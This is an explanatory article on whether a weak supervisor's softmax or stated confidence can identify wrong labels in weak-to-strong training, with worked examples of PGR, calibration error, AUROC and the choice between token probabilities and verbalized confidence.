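# Using a weak supervisor's softmax confidence to judge whether its labels are correct

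## What a weak supervisor's confidence can say about its labels

Machine-learning classifiers usually learn from labelled examples, but trusted labels are often scarce. One solution is to train a small model on the few trusted labels, have it label a much larger set of new examples, and train a larger model on those labels. The small model is the *weak supervisor*, its answers are *weak labels*, and the larger model is the *strong student*. Some of the weak labels are wrong, and nobody has checked which. However, the supervisor produces a probability along with each answer, which takes no extra computation. If correct labels tended to have high probabilities and wrong labels low ones, a developer could discard the doubtful labels, or at least estimate how many errors remain. Whether a developer can use the probabilities this way depends on two properties, and a supervisor can have either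 one without the other.

### Weak-to-strong training

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used this arrangement as an analogy for a problem in AI safety. Developers steered their models mainly with human judgements of the models' output, and that method fails once the output is too complicated for people to judge. Burns and colleagues used a small language model to stand in for the human and a large one to stand in for a model more capable than its supervisors. They then measured how much of the large model's ability they could bring out by training it on the small model's flawed labels.

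For language tasks, "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" took 22 public datasets, on subjects such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, and turned each into yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question became several examples, each asking whether one candidate answer was correct. The paper split every dataset in half, keeping examples that shared a question or premise on the same side. It fine-tuned the small model (trained it further on the specific task) on the trusted answers in one half, then used the model's predictions on the other half as the weak labels. Anyone who plans to use confidence needs that split too, because a model can memorise its training examples, and high confidence in a memorised answer is little evidence of how the model does on new ones.

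The large model then trained on the weak labels. For comparison, Burns and colleagues also trained a large model on trusted answers, which gave them a ceiling. Their summary figure, *performance gap recovered* (PGR), is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

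If a supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 85%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A student that only copies its supervisor has a PGR of 0. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled language tasks for GPT-4, the student typically recovered around half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

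Researchers still use PGR. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports results from a setup in which a small Qwen chat model supervised a larger Qwen base model. Two human researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days, and a group of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five further days. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also says that the results vanished in production.

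Published recovery figures are easy to misread because researchers subtract different baselines. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures recovery from the student's accuracy before training, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's accuracy. In one of the paper's comparisons, averaged over five question-answering benchmarks, a supervisor with 52.6% accuracy labelled data for a student that already had 79.4% accuracy. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's accuracy to 86.0%, and training on trusted answers raised it to 87.0%, so the weak labels achieved a recovery of 87%. The same accuracies give a PGR of 0.97, but the student would have had a PGR of 0.78 before any training.

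Unlike the errors in ordinary noisy data, the errors in weak labels depend on the example, so the student can learn them as consistent mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. But this dependence may also make confidence useful. No score computed from the example could find random errors, but a score that tracks difficulty can find errors if they are concentrated on examples that are hard for the supervisor.

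### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each possible answer, called a *logit*. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ possible answers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A language model's output layer normally produces a logit for every token, or word fragment, that could come next. Burns and colleagues replaced this layer with one that has two outputs, and initialized it with the model's existing weights for the tokens "0" and "1". If the two logits for an example are 3.27 and 0.50, their exponentials are about 26.3 and 1.65, so the probabilities are 0.941 and 0.059. The weak label is the first answer, and the supervisor's *confidence* in it is 0.941. This standard score, the largest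 of the class probabilities, is called the *maximum softmax probability*. With two classes it cannot fall below 0.5, because the label is always the more likely answer.

A developer can train the student on the supervisor's answer alone, a *hard label*, or on its full set of probabilities, a *soft label*. Burns and colleagues used soft labels for the language tasks. In the preference task, the supervisor gave each reply a single logit, and the label was the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, which is equivalent to a two-class softmax. For chess puzzles they used hard labels, keeping only the move that the supervisor rated most likely.

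Softmax guarantees only that its outputs are positive and add up to one, so a confidence of 0.941 doesn't by itself mean that the label has a 94.1% chance of being right. Any relationship between confidence and accuracy has to come from training, and a developer has to check it.

### Calibration and ranking

One thing to check is whether labels with confidence 0.9 are right nine times in ten. This is *calibration*. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

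$$P(\text{label is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

The other check, *ranking*, is whether right labels tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the exact values are. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls a score with this property discriminative.

An invented example makes both measurable. A weak supervisor has labelled 10,000 yes-or-no examples, and its confidence takes just five values, with 2,000 labels at each. Someone has compared all the labels with trusted answers. (In practice only a small *checked sample* would have trusted answers.)

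| Stated confidence | Right labels | Wrong labels | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| 0.692 | 1,200 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.092 |
| 0.845 | 1,400 | 600 | 0.70 | 0.145 |
| 0.941 | 1,600 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.141 |
| 0.988 | 1,800 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.088 |
| Average 0.793 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.093 |

This supervisor is *overconfident*: its stated confidence exceeds the share of labels that are right. The usual summary of such gaps is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Guo and colleagues compute it by sorting predictions into $M$ groups by confidence, taking the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and weighting each difference by the group's share of the data:

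$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\,\bigr|$$

Each group here holds a fifth of the labels, so the ECE is (0.000 + 0.092 + 0.145 + 0.141 + 0.088) / 5 = 0.093. This equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, 0.793 − 0.700, because no group is underconfident. If some groups were overconfident and others underconfident, their gaps would partly cancel in the overall averages, and the ECE would be larger than that difference. Real confidence scores take thousands of distinct values, so the developer has to choose how to group them, and an ECE computed from a small sample is also biased.

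The usual measure for ranking is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right label has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as half. *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) gives an equivalent calculation over all pairs of one right and one wrong label, which adds the number of pairs in the right order to half the number of ties and divides by the total number of pairs. With 7,000 right and 3,000 wrong labels, there are 21 million pairs.

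| Stated confidence | Right labels | Wrong labels with lower confidence | Wrong labels with equal confidence | Credit per right label | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 0.692 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,400 | 1,680,000 |
| 0.845 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 600 | 2,100 | 2,940,000 |
| 0.941 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 400 | 2,600 | 4,160,000 |
| 0.988 | 1,800 | 2,800 | 200 | 2,900 | 5,220,000 |

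The credits add up to 14.5 million, so the AUROC is 14.5 / 21 = 0.69. Random ordering would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The AUROC is no higher, even though the supervisor's accuracy climbs steadily from 50% to 90% as its confidence rises, because 2,200 of the 7,000 right labels are in the two least confident groups and 600 of the 3,000 wrong ones are in the two most confident.

Replacing each stated confidence with the actual accuracy of its group, so that 0.988 becomes 0.90, 0.941 becomes 0.80, and so on, reduces the ECE to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.69 because the labels are still ranked in the same order. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) calls calibration "the fixable part." A correction that rescales a single score and keeps its order cannot make the score better at separating right labels from wrong ones, although a method that uses further information about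 each example sometimes can.

In the extreme case, a supervisor assigns 0.70 to every label and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5 because all 21 million pairs of one correct and one incorrect label are tied. Its confidence matches its accuracy over the whole dataset but is useless for deciding which labels to drop.

Confidence can also rank labels perfectly but be badly calibrated. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives an example with scores just above or below one half. In the weak-supervisor setting, if every right label has confidence 0.51 and every wrong one has 0.50, the AUROC is 1. At 70% accuracy the ECE is about 0.49, since the labels at 0.51 are always right and the labels at 0.50 never are. A single overall score can therefore mislead. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the predicted probability and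 the outcome, mixes calibration with ranking, so a poor value does not show which of them is poor.

If a weak supervisor makes any errors, its maximum softmax probability can't both rank every correct label above every wrong one and be perfectly calibrated. Doing both would require a confidence of 0 on every wrong label, but the largest of $K$ probabilities is never below $1/K$, as *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out.

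### What each use of confidence requires

Suppose a developer wants to keep the 40% of labels with the highest confidence. In the example, those are the 4,000 labels at 0.941 and 0.988, of which 3,400 are right. The share of all labels that are kept is the filter's *coverage*, here 0.40, and the share of kept labels that are right is their *purity*, here 0.85, up from 0.70 without filtering. The supervisor's overconfidence doesn't affect this result, because keeping a fixed fraction of labels depends only on how the scores rank them. If the five scores had been 0.50 to 0.90, or 1 to 5, the filter would have kept the same 4,000 labels.

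Good ranking doesn't guarantee pure labels, because purity also depends on how many labels were right to begin with. If a supervisor's right and wrong labels are each spread over the five confidence values in the same proportions as before, but only 30% of its labels are right, its AUROC is still 0.69. However, only 62% of its labels at 0.988 are right, down from 90%. Purity also varied despite similar ranking when Uzunoğlu and colleagues scored labels with a small network that they trained to predict whether a weak label is correct. On two sets of mathematics problems, with different supervisors, the AUROC was 0.83 and 0.84 and the ECE was 0.11 and 0.14, but the purity of the retained labels was 0.69 on one set and 0.95 on the other.

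A fixed cut-off, however, can mislead a developer who reads the score as a probability. "Keep everything at 0.9 or above" seems to guarantee at least 90% purity, but in the example it keeps the same 4,000 labels at 85% purity. Their average confidence is 0.9645, which implies about 140 errors, and there are 600. With calibrated scores, the same rule would have kept only the top 2,000 labels, and 90% of them would have been correct. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* argues that a developer can avoid this problem by using checked data to find the score above which few enough errors remain, then applying that cut-off to the rest. A developer content with 85% purity would set the cut-off at 0.941, and it would not matter that 0.941 is the wrong probability. This works as long as the new data resemble the checked data. In that paper's own image-classification experiments,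 the error guarantees started to break once the images were corrupted.

Estimating how many labels are wrong also requires calibrated confidence. If confidence were calibrated, its average would equal the accuracy of the labels, and a developer could calculate the number of errors without checking any labels. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) starts from this estimate, then adjusts the confidence scores on validation data before using their average on new data. In the example, the unadjusted average of 0.793 implies about 2,070 wrong labels, but the true number is 3,000. The supervisor that always assigns 0.70 would give the correct number, even though its confidence cannot show which labels are wrong.

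Soft-label training uses the weak supervisor's probabilities as targets, so doubtful labels count for less without anyone having to choose a cut-off. An example at 0.500 has a target split evenly between the two answers and pushes the student toward neither, whereas hard-label training would give the 1,000 wrong answers in that group full weight. But the standard training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the target, so the student also learns any errors in those probabilities. At stated confidence 0.988, one label in ten is wrong, but the target gives the other answer a probability of only 0.012, about an eighth of the observed error rate.

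Researchers ran into the same difficulty with distillation, an older method that trains a student to match a teacher's probabilities. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) argues that the teacher must not be overconfident, and smooths the teacher's probabilities before passing them to the student. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) warns that even smoothed targets can be too sharp and still pass confident mistakes to the student. For weak-to-strong training, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and calibration error, and concludes that the supervisor must generalize well and be well calibrated.

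Students don't inherit all of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with these mistakes than smaller students did, despite training on the same labels. They also described their weak labels as "typically well-calibrated". If so, soft targets would have misled their students very little. We can't assume the same for a supervisor like the one in the table, which has an ECE of 0.093, and a developer can't tell from the confidence scores alone which kind of supervisor they have.

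## Getting a confidence score from a language model: probabilities or stated confidence

Burns and colleagues gave their weak supervisors an output layer with two outputs, so there is little doubt about which score to use as confidence. Many other supervisors are ordinary language models that write their answers as text, which gives a developer several scores to choose from. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) distinguished three in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*: the probability a model assigns to its answer, the probability it assigns to the word "True" after that answer, and a *verbalized confidence*, which the model writes out as a number or phrase, such as "61%" or "medium confidence".

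Some commercial services don't provide logits or token probabilities, so people who use those models often have only the model's stated confidence. A developer who runs a small open-weight supervisor can usually get either. The choice matters because each of these scores also varies for reasons unrelated to whether the label is right.

### Class scores and pairs of responses

If the supervisor has one output per class, its confidence is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$. The developer fixes the classes in advance, so the wording and length of an answer cannot affect the score. But fine-tuning that output layer can make the confidence too high.

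For preference labels, the softmax over two responses' scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, reduces to a sigmoid of their difference:

$$P(\text{first is better}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Scores of 2.1 and 1.3 differ by 0.8, which gives a softmax confidence of 0.69 in the higher-scoring response. Scores of 12.1 and 11.3 give the same confidence because the difference is the same, so the confidence can't show whether both responses are good or both are bad. Factors other than quality can also affect the confidence by changing the difference between the scores. If a supervisor adds one point to the longer response regardless of quality, two equally good responses get a confidence of 0.73 in favour of the longer one.

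### Answer letters in multiple-choice questions

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions assigns a probability to every token that could come next, including tokens that aren't answers. Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.42, "B" 0.18, "C" 0.07 and "D" 0.03. The other 0.30 goes to words such as "The", with which it might have begun a sentence. The label is A, but 0.42 understates the model's preference for A over the other options. The usual remedy is to divide by the total probability of the valid letters $L$:

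$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{chosen letter})}{\sum_{l \in L} P(l)} = \frac{0.42}{0.70} = 0.60$$

The other options become 0.26, 0.10 and 0.04. Applying the softmax to only the four letters' logits gives the same numbers. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recommends this renormalization because the confidence should cover the same set of answers as the correctness check.

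Renormalization can change whether a model looks calibrated. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed the ECE with raw and renormalized probabilities for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, and the two values differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 after renormalization. However, renormalization can also hide the fact that a model would almost never answer with one of the expected letters. If the four letters together hold only 1% of the probability, the renormalized confidence may still be 0.95. A developer should therefore record the letters' total probability as well as the renormalized confidence.

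Models can also favor a letter or position regardless of which option is there. Shen (2026) found in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Always choosing the first letter would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same rule scored 24.8%. Position can distort confidence as well as accuracy. If an answer gets 0.60 as option A and 0.36 as option C, neither figure cleanly measures the model's belief in that answer. Averaging the confidence over several orders (0.48 for these two) reduces the effect but multiplies the computation.

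The content of an option can cause a similar bias. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. The yes-or-no format that Burns and colleagues used has no option letters.

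### Answers written out in full

When the label is a phrase, the model produces it one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer $y$ to question $x$ is a product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Longer answers get lower products even when the model is equally sure of every token. If each token has probability 0.8, a two-token answer gets 0.64 and an eight-token answer gets 0.17. Length normalization replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

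$$\text{confidence} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

Averaging the log-probabilities gives both answers a score of 0.80. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares summed and averaged log-probabilities on ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. With an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.576 for the sum and 0.383 for the average.

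Averaging can hide an improbable token among probable ones. Suppose the answer is "the Treaty of Versailles", where "the", "Treaty" and "of" each have probability 0.95 and "Versailles" is a single token with probability 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.71, even though the only word that decides whether the answer is right has a low probability.

Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". If a model assigns 0.40 to one wording, 0.35 to the other and 0.25 to a wrong answer, its confidence in the label is 0.40, although the two correct wordings total 0.75. To add their probabilities, a developer has to decide which strings mean the same thing. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used a second language model for this in *Just Ask for Calibration*. The problem mostly disappears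 when the model sees a list of options and answers with a letter. Kadavath and colleagues considered seeing the options first crucial for calibration.

### Probabilities read after written reasoning

Many models answer more accurately if they write out their reasoning first, but this makes the probability of the final answer much less informative. The model could have written many different pieces of reasoning $r$, and its overall probability for answer $a$ averages over them:

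$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

A developer who reads the token probability after one piece of reasoning gets only $P(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question $x$ and that reasoning $r$. If the reasoning ends by arguing for option C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, even if half of the other possible attempts would have ended at B. Agreement across repeated attempts estimates $P(a \mid x)$, which averages over the possible reasoning, but it requires generating every answer several times.

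Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, measured how reasoning before answering affects confidence in seven models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Every model gave its chosen option a higher average probability after reasoning, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.11 to 0.28. ECE fell slightly for two OpenAI models, including GPT-4o (from 0.13 to 0.11), because reasoning also made them more accurate. When Fu and colleagues compared only questions where reasoning hadn't changed the answer, calibration got worse in all seven models.

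*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports a more extreme version in models that answer questions about images. After a model had reasoned and answered once, the researchers asked it to do both again with the earlier text still in its context. The probability of the new answer rose close to one.

The small differences that remain may still carry some information. In an example from Fu and colleagues, the model gave 94% to a wrong answer it reached through coherent but mistaken reasoning, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. One example can't establish that confidence generally ranks correct answers above wrong ones, and the paper measured ECE and the Brier score, not AUROC. But it is a reason to store log-probabilities at full precision, since rounding 0.9991 and 0.9999 to 1.00 makes two different scores tie.

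The developer can also ask the supervisor to answer without reasoning and use the probability from that prompt. This direct answer may differ from the label that the supervisor reached by reasoning. If it does, the developer needs the probability of that label under the direct prompt, which may be low.

### The probability of "True"

Instead of scoring the answer's own tokens, a developer can show the model the question with its proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues call the resulting score P(True):

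$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{``True''} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{``True''} \mid x, y) + P(\text{``False''} \mid x, y)}$$

P(True) always scores the same word, so the answer's length and competing wordings no longer affect the probability directly. P(True) can also fall below one half for the label the model chose, unlike a two-class maximum softmax probability. Tokenizers often have separate tokens for "True", "TRUE" and "True" with a leading space, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* sums their probabilities. In the ARC-Challenge comparison above, P(True) had an ECE of 0.320 with one prompt and 0.339 with another, which is better than either score from the answer's own tokens but still poor.

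P(True) depends heavily on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples, it was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped more, especially for short answers.

Models were also worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may fall near its boundary between true and false, or that the model may be overconfident about what it wrote. A supervisor that checks its own labels has the same difficulty.

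### Verbalized confidence

To get verbalized confidence, a user prompts the model for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct, and a program extracts the number from the reply. This works through any text interface, but some replies contain no usable number. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that with one wording of the task, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence for under 5% of examples on three of five datasets. In Shen's tests, Llama-3.2-1B gave a usable confidence 71.6% of the time, while ten other models exceeded 99%. Discarding labels without a number also filters the data, possibly in a biased way.

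A larger problem is that models state very few different confidence values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews. The model stated eight different confidence values across the whole dataset, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Rescaling confidence*, looked at the number tokens to which two large models gave the highest probability on a scale from 0 to 100. Multiples of five received over 92% of the probability among the top five tokens. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often round numbers occur in pretraining text. The share fell below 70% when they changed the scale to 0–20.

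Ties limit what a filter can do, because no threshold can separate two labels with the same score. On the film reviews, one cut-off for Qwen3-32B discarded 23.6% of the labels, and the rest were 97.9% accurate. The next available cut-off discarded 39.7% and left labels that were 98.7% accurate. A developer who required 98% accuracy would have had to use the second cut-off and discard about another sixth of all the labels, even though the first missed the target by only 0.1 percentage points.

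If token probabilities are available, they can break most of the ties. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace each stated digit with its expected value under the model's distribution over digits:

$$\text{confidence (\%)} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units} = d)$$

Suppose the model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the first digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the second. The expected digits are 8.7 and 4, so the score is 87 + 4 = 91. This is an approximation because the formula treats the digits as independent, although the probabilities for the second digit depend on the first. On the film reviews, the formula produced 630 different values instead of eight, and reaching 98% accuracy meant discarding only 28.1% of the labels. However, it requires access to token probabilities, which verbalized confidence was supposed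 to make unnecessary.

Verbalized confidence also depends on wording. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave models two accepted forms of the same correct trivia answer and asked for their confidence in each. Confidence was 0.114 higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first listed alternative. They also paired each question's correct answer with a plausible wrong answer from another model. The models gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of pairs and gave the correct one lower confidence in 22%. If ties count as half correct, as in AUROC, the models ranked only 55% of these pairs correctly.

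### Comparisons of the two kinds of score

Early results seemed to favour token probabilities for some models and stated confidence for others. Kadavath and colleagues tested base models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that the largest models' probabilities for lettered options were well calibrated. Calibration generally improved with size. Tian and colleagues later studied chat models trained on human preferences. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the model's own answer probabilities. On science questions, stated confidence in a single guess did little better than the probabilities (0.201 against 0.219), but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the ECE to 0.056.

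Those gains were mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the answers left after dropping the least confident ones, averaged over all cut-offs. This measure depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. By that measure, GPT-4's single-guess verbalized confidence was slightly worse on trivia (0.937 against 0.950) and slightly better on science (0.843 against 0.820). The difference between calibration and ranking is clearer for Llama-2-70B-chat, the one open-weight model in the study. Its verbalized confidence cut the ECE on trivia from 0.151 to 0.071, but the ranking measure also fell, from 0.865 to 0.793. Ranking also got worse on science but improved on TruthfulQA. Filtering the trivia labels by Llama's verbalized confidence would have kept more wrong ones despite the better calibration.

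Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less favourable results for verbalized confidence in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. Karmakar and Chatterjee cite the paper as showing that models are systematically overconfident, especially on harder tasks. Kim and Kang cite it as showing that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence.

Newer comparisons still disagree:

| Models and setting | AUROC, token | AUROC, verbalized | ECE, token | ECE, verbalized |
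|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kang: five 7–9B models, token score read after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.702 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Kim and Kang: same answers, token score read in the prompt that produced them | 0.757 | 0.702 | 0.308 | 0.433 |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues: Qwen3-32B, four classification datasets | 0.623 | 0.661 | 0.283 | 0.235 |
| Karmakar and Chatterjee: five 3–8B models, MMLU-Pro | – | – | 0.243 | 0.679 |

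The first two rows come from an experiment that explains part of the disagreement. Kim and Kang kept the models' existing answers, verbalized confidence and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text placed before each answer when measuring its token probability. Verbalized confidence ranked the answers better on average when that text was the bare question, but token probabilities ranked them better when it was the original prompt. The original prompt raised the token score's AUROC in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so it changed the order of the answers and not only the scale of the scores. Most of the change came from the instruction. A prompt that asked for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, brought the two scores roughly level.

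The token ECEs in those rows are misleadingly close. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the original prompt, so the models went from mostly underconfident to overconfident by a similar amount. A developer should therefore read the probabilities in the same prompt that produced the labels, and can't reuse a threshold or a correction from a different prompt. The prompt mattered much less with lettered options. The AUROC comparison shifted by only 0.043 on average, and which score was better never changed.

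Merdjanovska and colleagues found that verbalized confidence did better than token probabilities for Qwen3-32B on both measures in the table. They also averaged accuracy over all cut-offs without assuming that a developer could split a group of tied labels. This counts ties against verbalized confidence, which scored 0.713, while token probabilities scored 0.723. Weighting the digits by their probabilities did best, at 0.736.

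Karmakar and Chatterjee measured calibration but not ranking. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question, their five main models answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly, but the models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Every model's verbalized ECE was worse than its token ECE on this test. On four easier benchmarks, the two were often nearly equal, and verbalized ECE was sometimes better.

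*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) covers the unusual task of having language models answer questions about another model's internal activations. In all four models tested, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, confidence stated directly as a number had the lowest AUROC and the highest ECE of five methods.

Some comparisons of calibration use corrected scores for one method and uncorrected scores for the other. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior (2026)* reports an ECE of 0.16–0.27 for verbalized confidence and 0.03–0.11 for token-based confidence, but the researchers had corrected only the token-based scores. A comparable correction lowered the verbalized ECE to 0.005–0.032. The paper treats the remaining difference in AUROC, which rescaling can't remove, as the real difference between the two methods.

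Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro and found a third signal that worked better than token probabilities or stated confidence. A separate language model, acting as a judge, scored each response for hedging, meaning how much doubt it expressed through phrases such as "probably" or "might". However, their token-probability score was averaged over the whole response, which included a short explanation, so it measured how predictable the explanation was as well as the answer. The hedging score also had an advantage with small models because they often failed to follow the instructions, and the judge rated those responses, many of which were wrong, as uncertain. A developer could catch such malformed responses without a judge.

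### Why stated confidence suited some large models

Part of the advantage that Tian and colleagues found for verbalized confidence came from comparing it with probabilities that preference training had already distorted. This training can make a model's answer probabilities far too concentrated, and they found that Llama-2-70B was less well calibrated after it. Most of the models were available only through commercial services, so Tian and colleagues also had to estimate the probabilities from ten sampled answers. Ten samples allow only steps of 0.1, although taking 20 samples from ChatGPT didn't meaningfully improve its calibration.

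High accuracy can also make stated confidence look calibrated when it barely changes from question to question. Across Shen's eleven instruction-tuned models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the median stated confidence was always between 0.80 and 1.00. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 33.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.497, while Qwen2.5-14B was right 91.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.023. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a nearly constant level of stated confidence, rather than because larger models expressed more doubt. This would also explain why Karmakar and Chatterjee's models did so badly on a hard test and acceptably on easier ones.

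This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4. Asking it for four guesses improved its calibration on the same science questions, so its stated values responded to the prompt. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that models trained to reason at length were generally better at stating confidence than other models, whether in words or as numbers. For a supervisor that reasons before it answers, stated confidence may be a useful alternative to a token probability that is always close to one. But both kinds of model became less well calibrated when they had to give an exact number instead of choosing from a set of ranges.

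### Whether this carries over to small supervisors

The evidence for small models is much weaker. Four of the models in Shen's study had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and their verbalized confidence had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.53 on both tests. Keeping the most confident 40% of such a model's labels would leave about the same share of errors as keeping a random 40%. The largest models reached only 0.63 to 0.66. Accuracy did not reliably predict AUROC, since Gemma-3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly but had an AUROC of 0.509.

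Token probabilities aren't always reliable in small models either. Tao and colleagues found that token scores from Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B were often close to random guessing, although the token score they used has the weakness described above. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's MMLU-Pro results, the token ECE ranged from 0.085 for Llama-3.2-3B to 0.497 for Gemma-3-4B. These models were also instruction-tuned, so distorted probabilities alone don't make verbalized confidence the better choice.

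Shen, Kim and Kang, and Karmakar and Chatterjee all tested released models without further training. A weak supervisor has usually been trained further on trusted labels for its task, which may change both kinds of score, and a supervisor with a classification head can't state a confidence. For a small supervisor that answers in text, the more promising starting point is the renormalized probability of its answer, measured in the labelling prompt before it writes any reasoning. Verbalized confidence would be a better choice only if it had a higher AUROC on a checked sample.

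## Measuring calibration on a small checked sample

Trusted answers are expensive, so a checked sample may contain only a few hundred labels. That is often enough to show that a supervisor is badly overconfident, but rarely enough to show that it is well calibrated, because with so few labels the standard estimate of the expected calibration error (ECE) tends to be well above zero even when the true value is zero.

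### Drawing and plotting the sample

A developer should draw the sample at random from the data that the supervisor will label, not from the supervisor's own training examples. The sample also shouldn't be limited to examples that people find easy to check, since the supervisor may find them easy too. For each sampled example, the developer records the supervisor's confidence $c_i$ and whether its label is right ($y_i = 1$) or wrong ($y_i = 0$).

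The developer then sorts the labels by confidence, divides them into *bins*, and plots each bin's share of right labels against its average confidence. This plot is called a *reliability diagram*. The points lie near the diagonal if the supervisor is calibrated and below it if the supervisor is overconfident. Each point needs an error bar. Suppose a developer checks 200 labels from the overconfident supervisor in the first section's table, 40 at each of its five confidence values. If 32 of the 40 labels at 0.941 are right, the 95% interval for their accuracy is about 0.65 to 0.90, which excludes 0.941. If 24 of the 40 at 0.692 are right, the interval is 0.45 to 0.74, which includes 0.692, so these labels alone aren't enough to show overconfidence.

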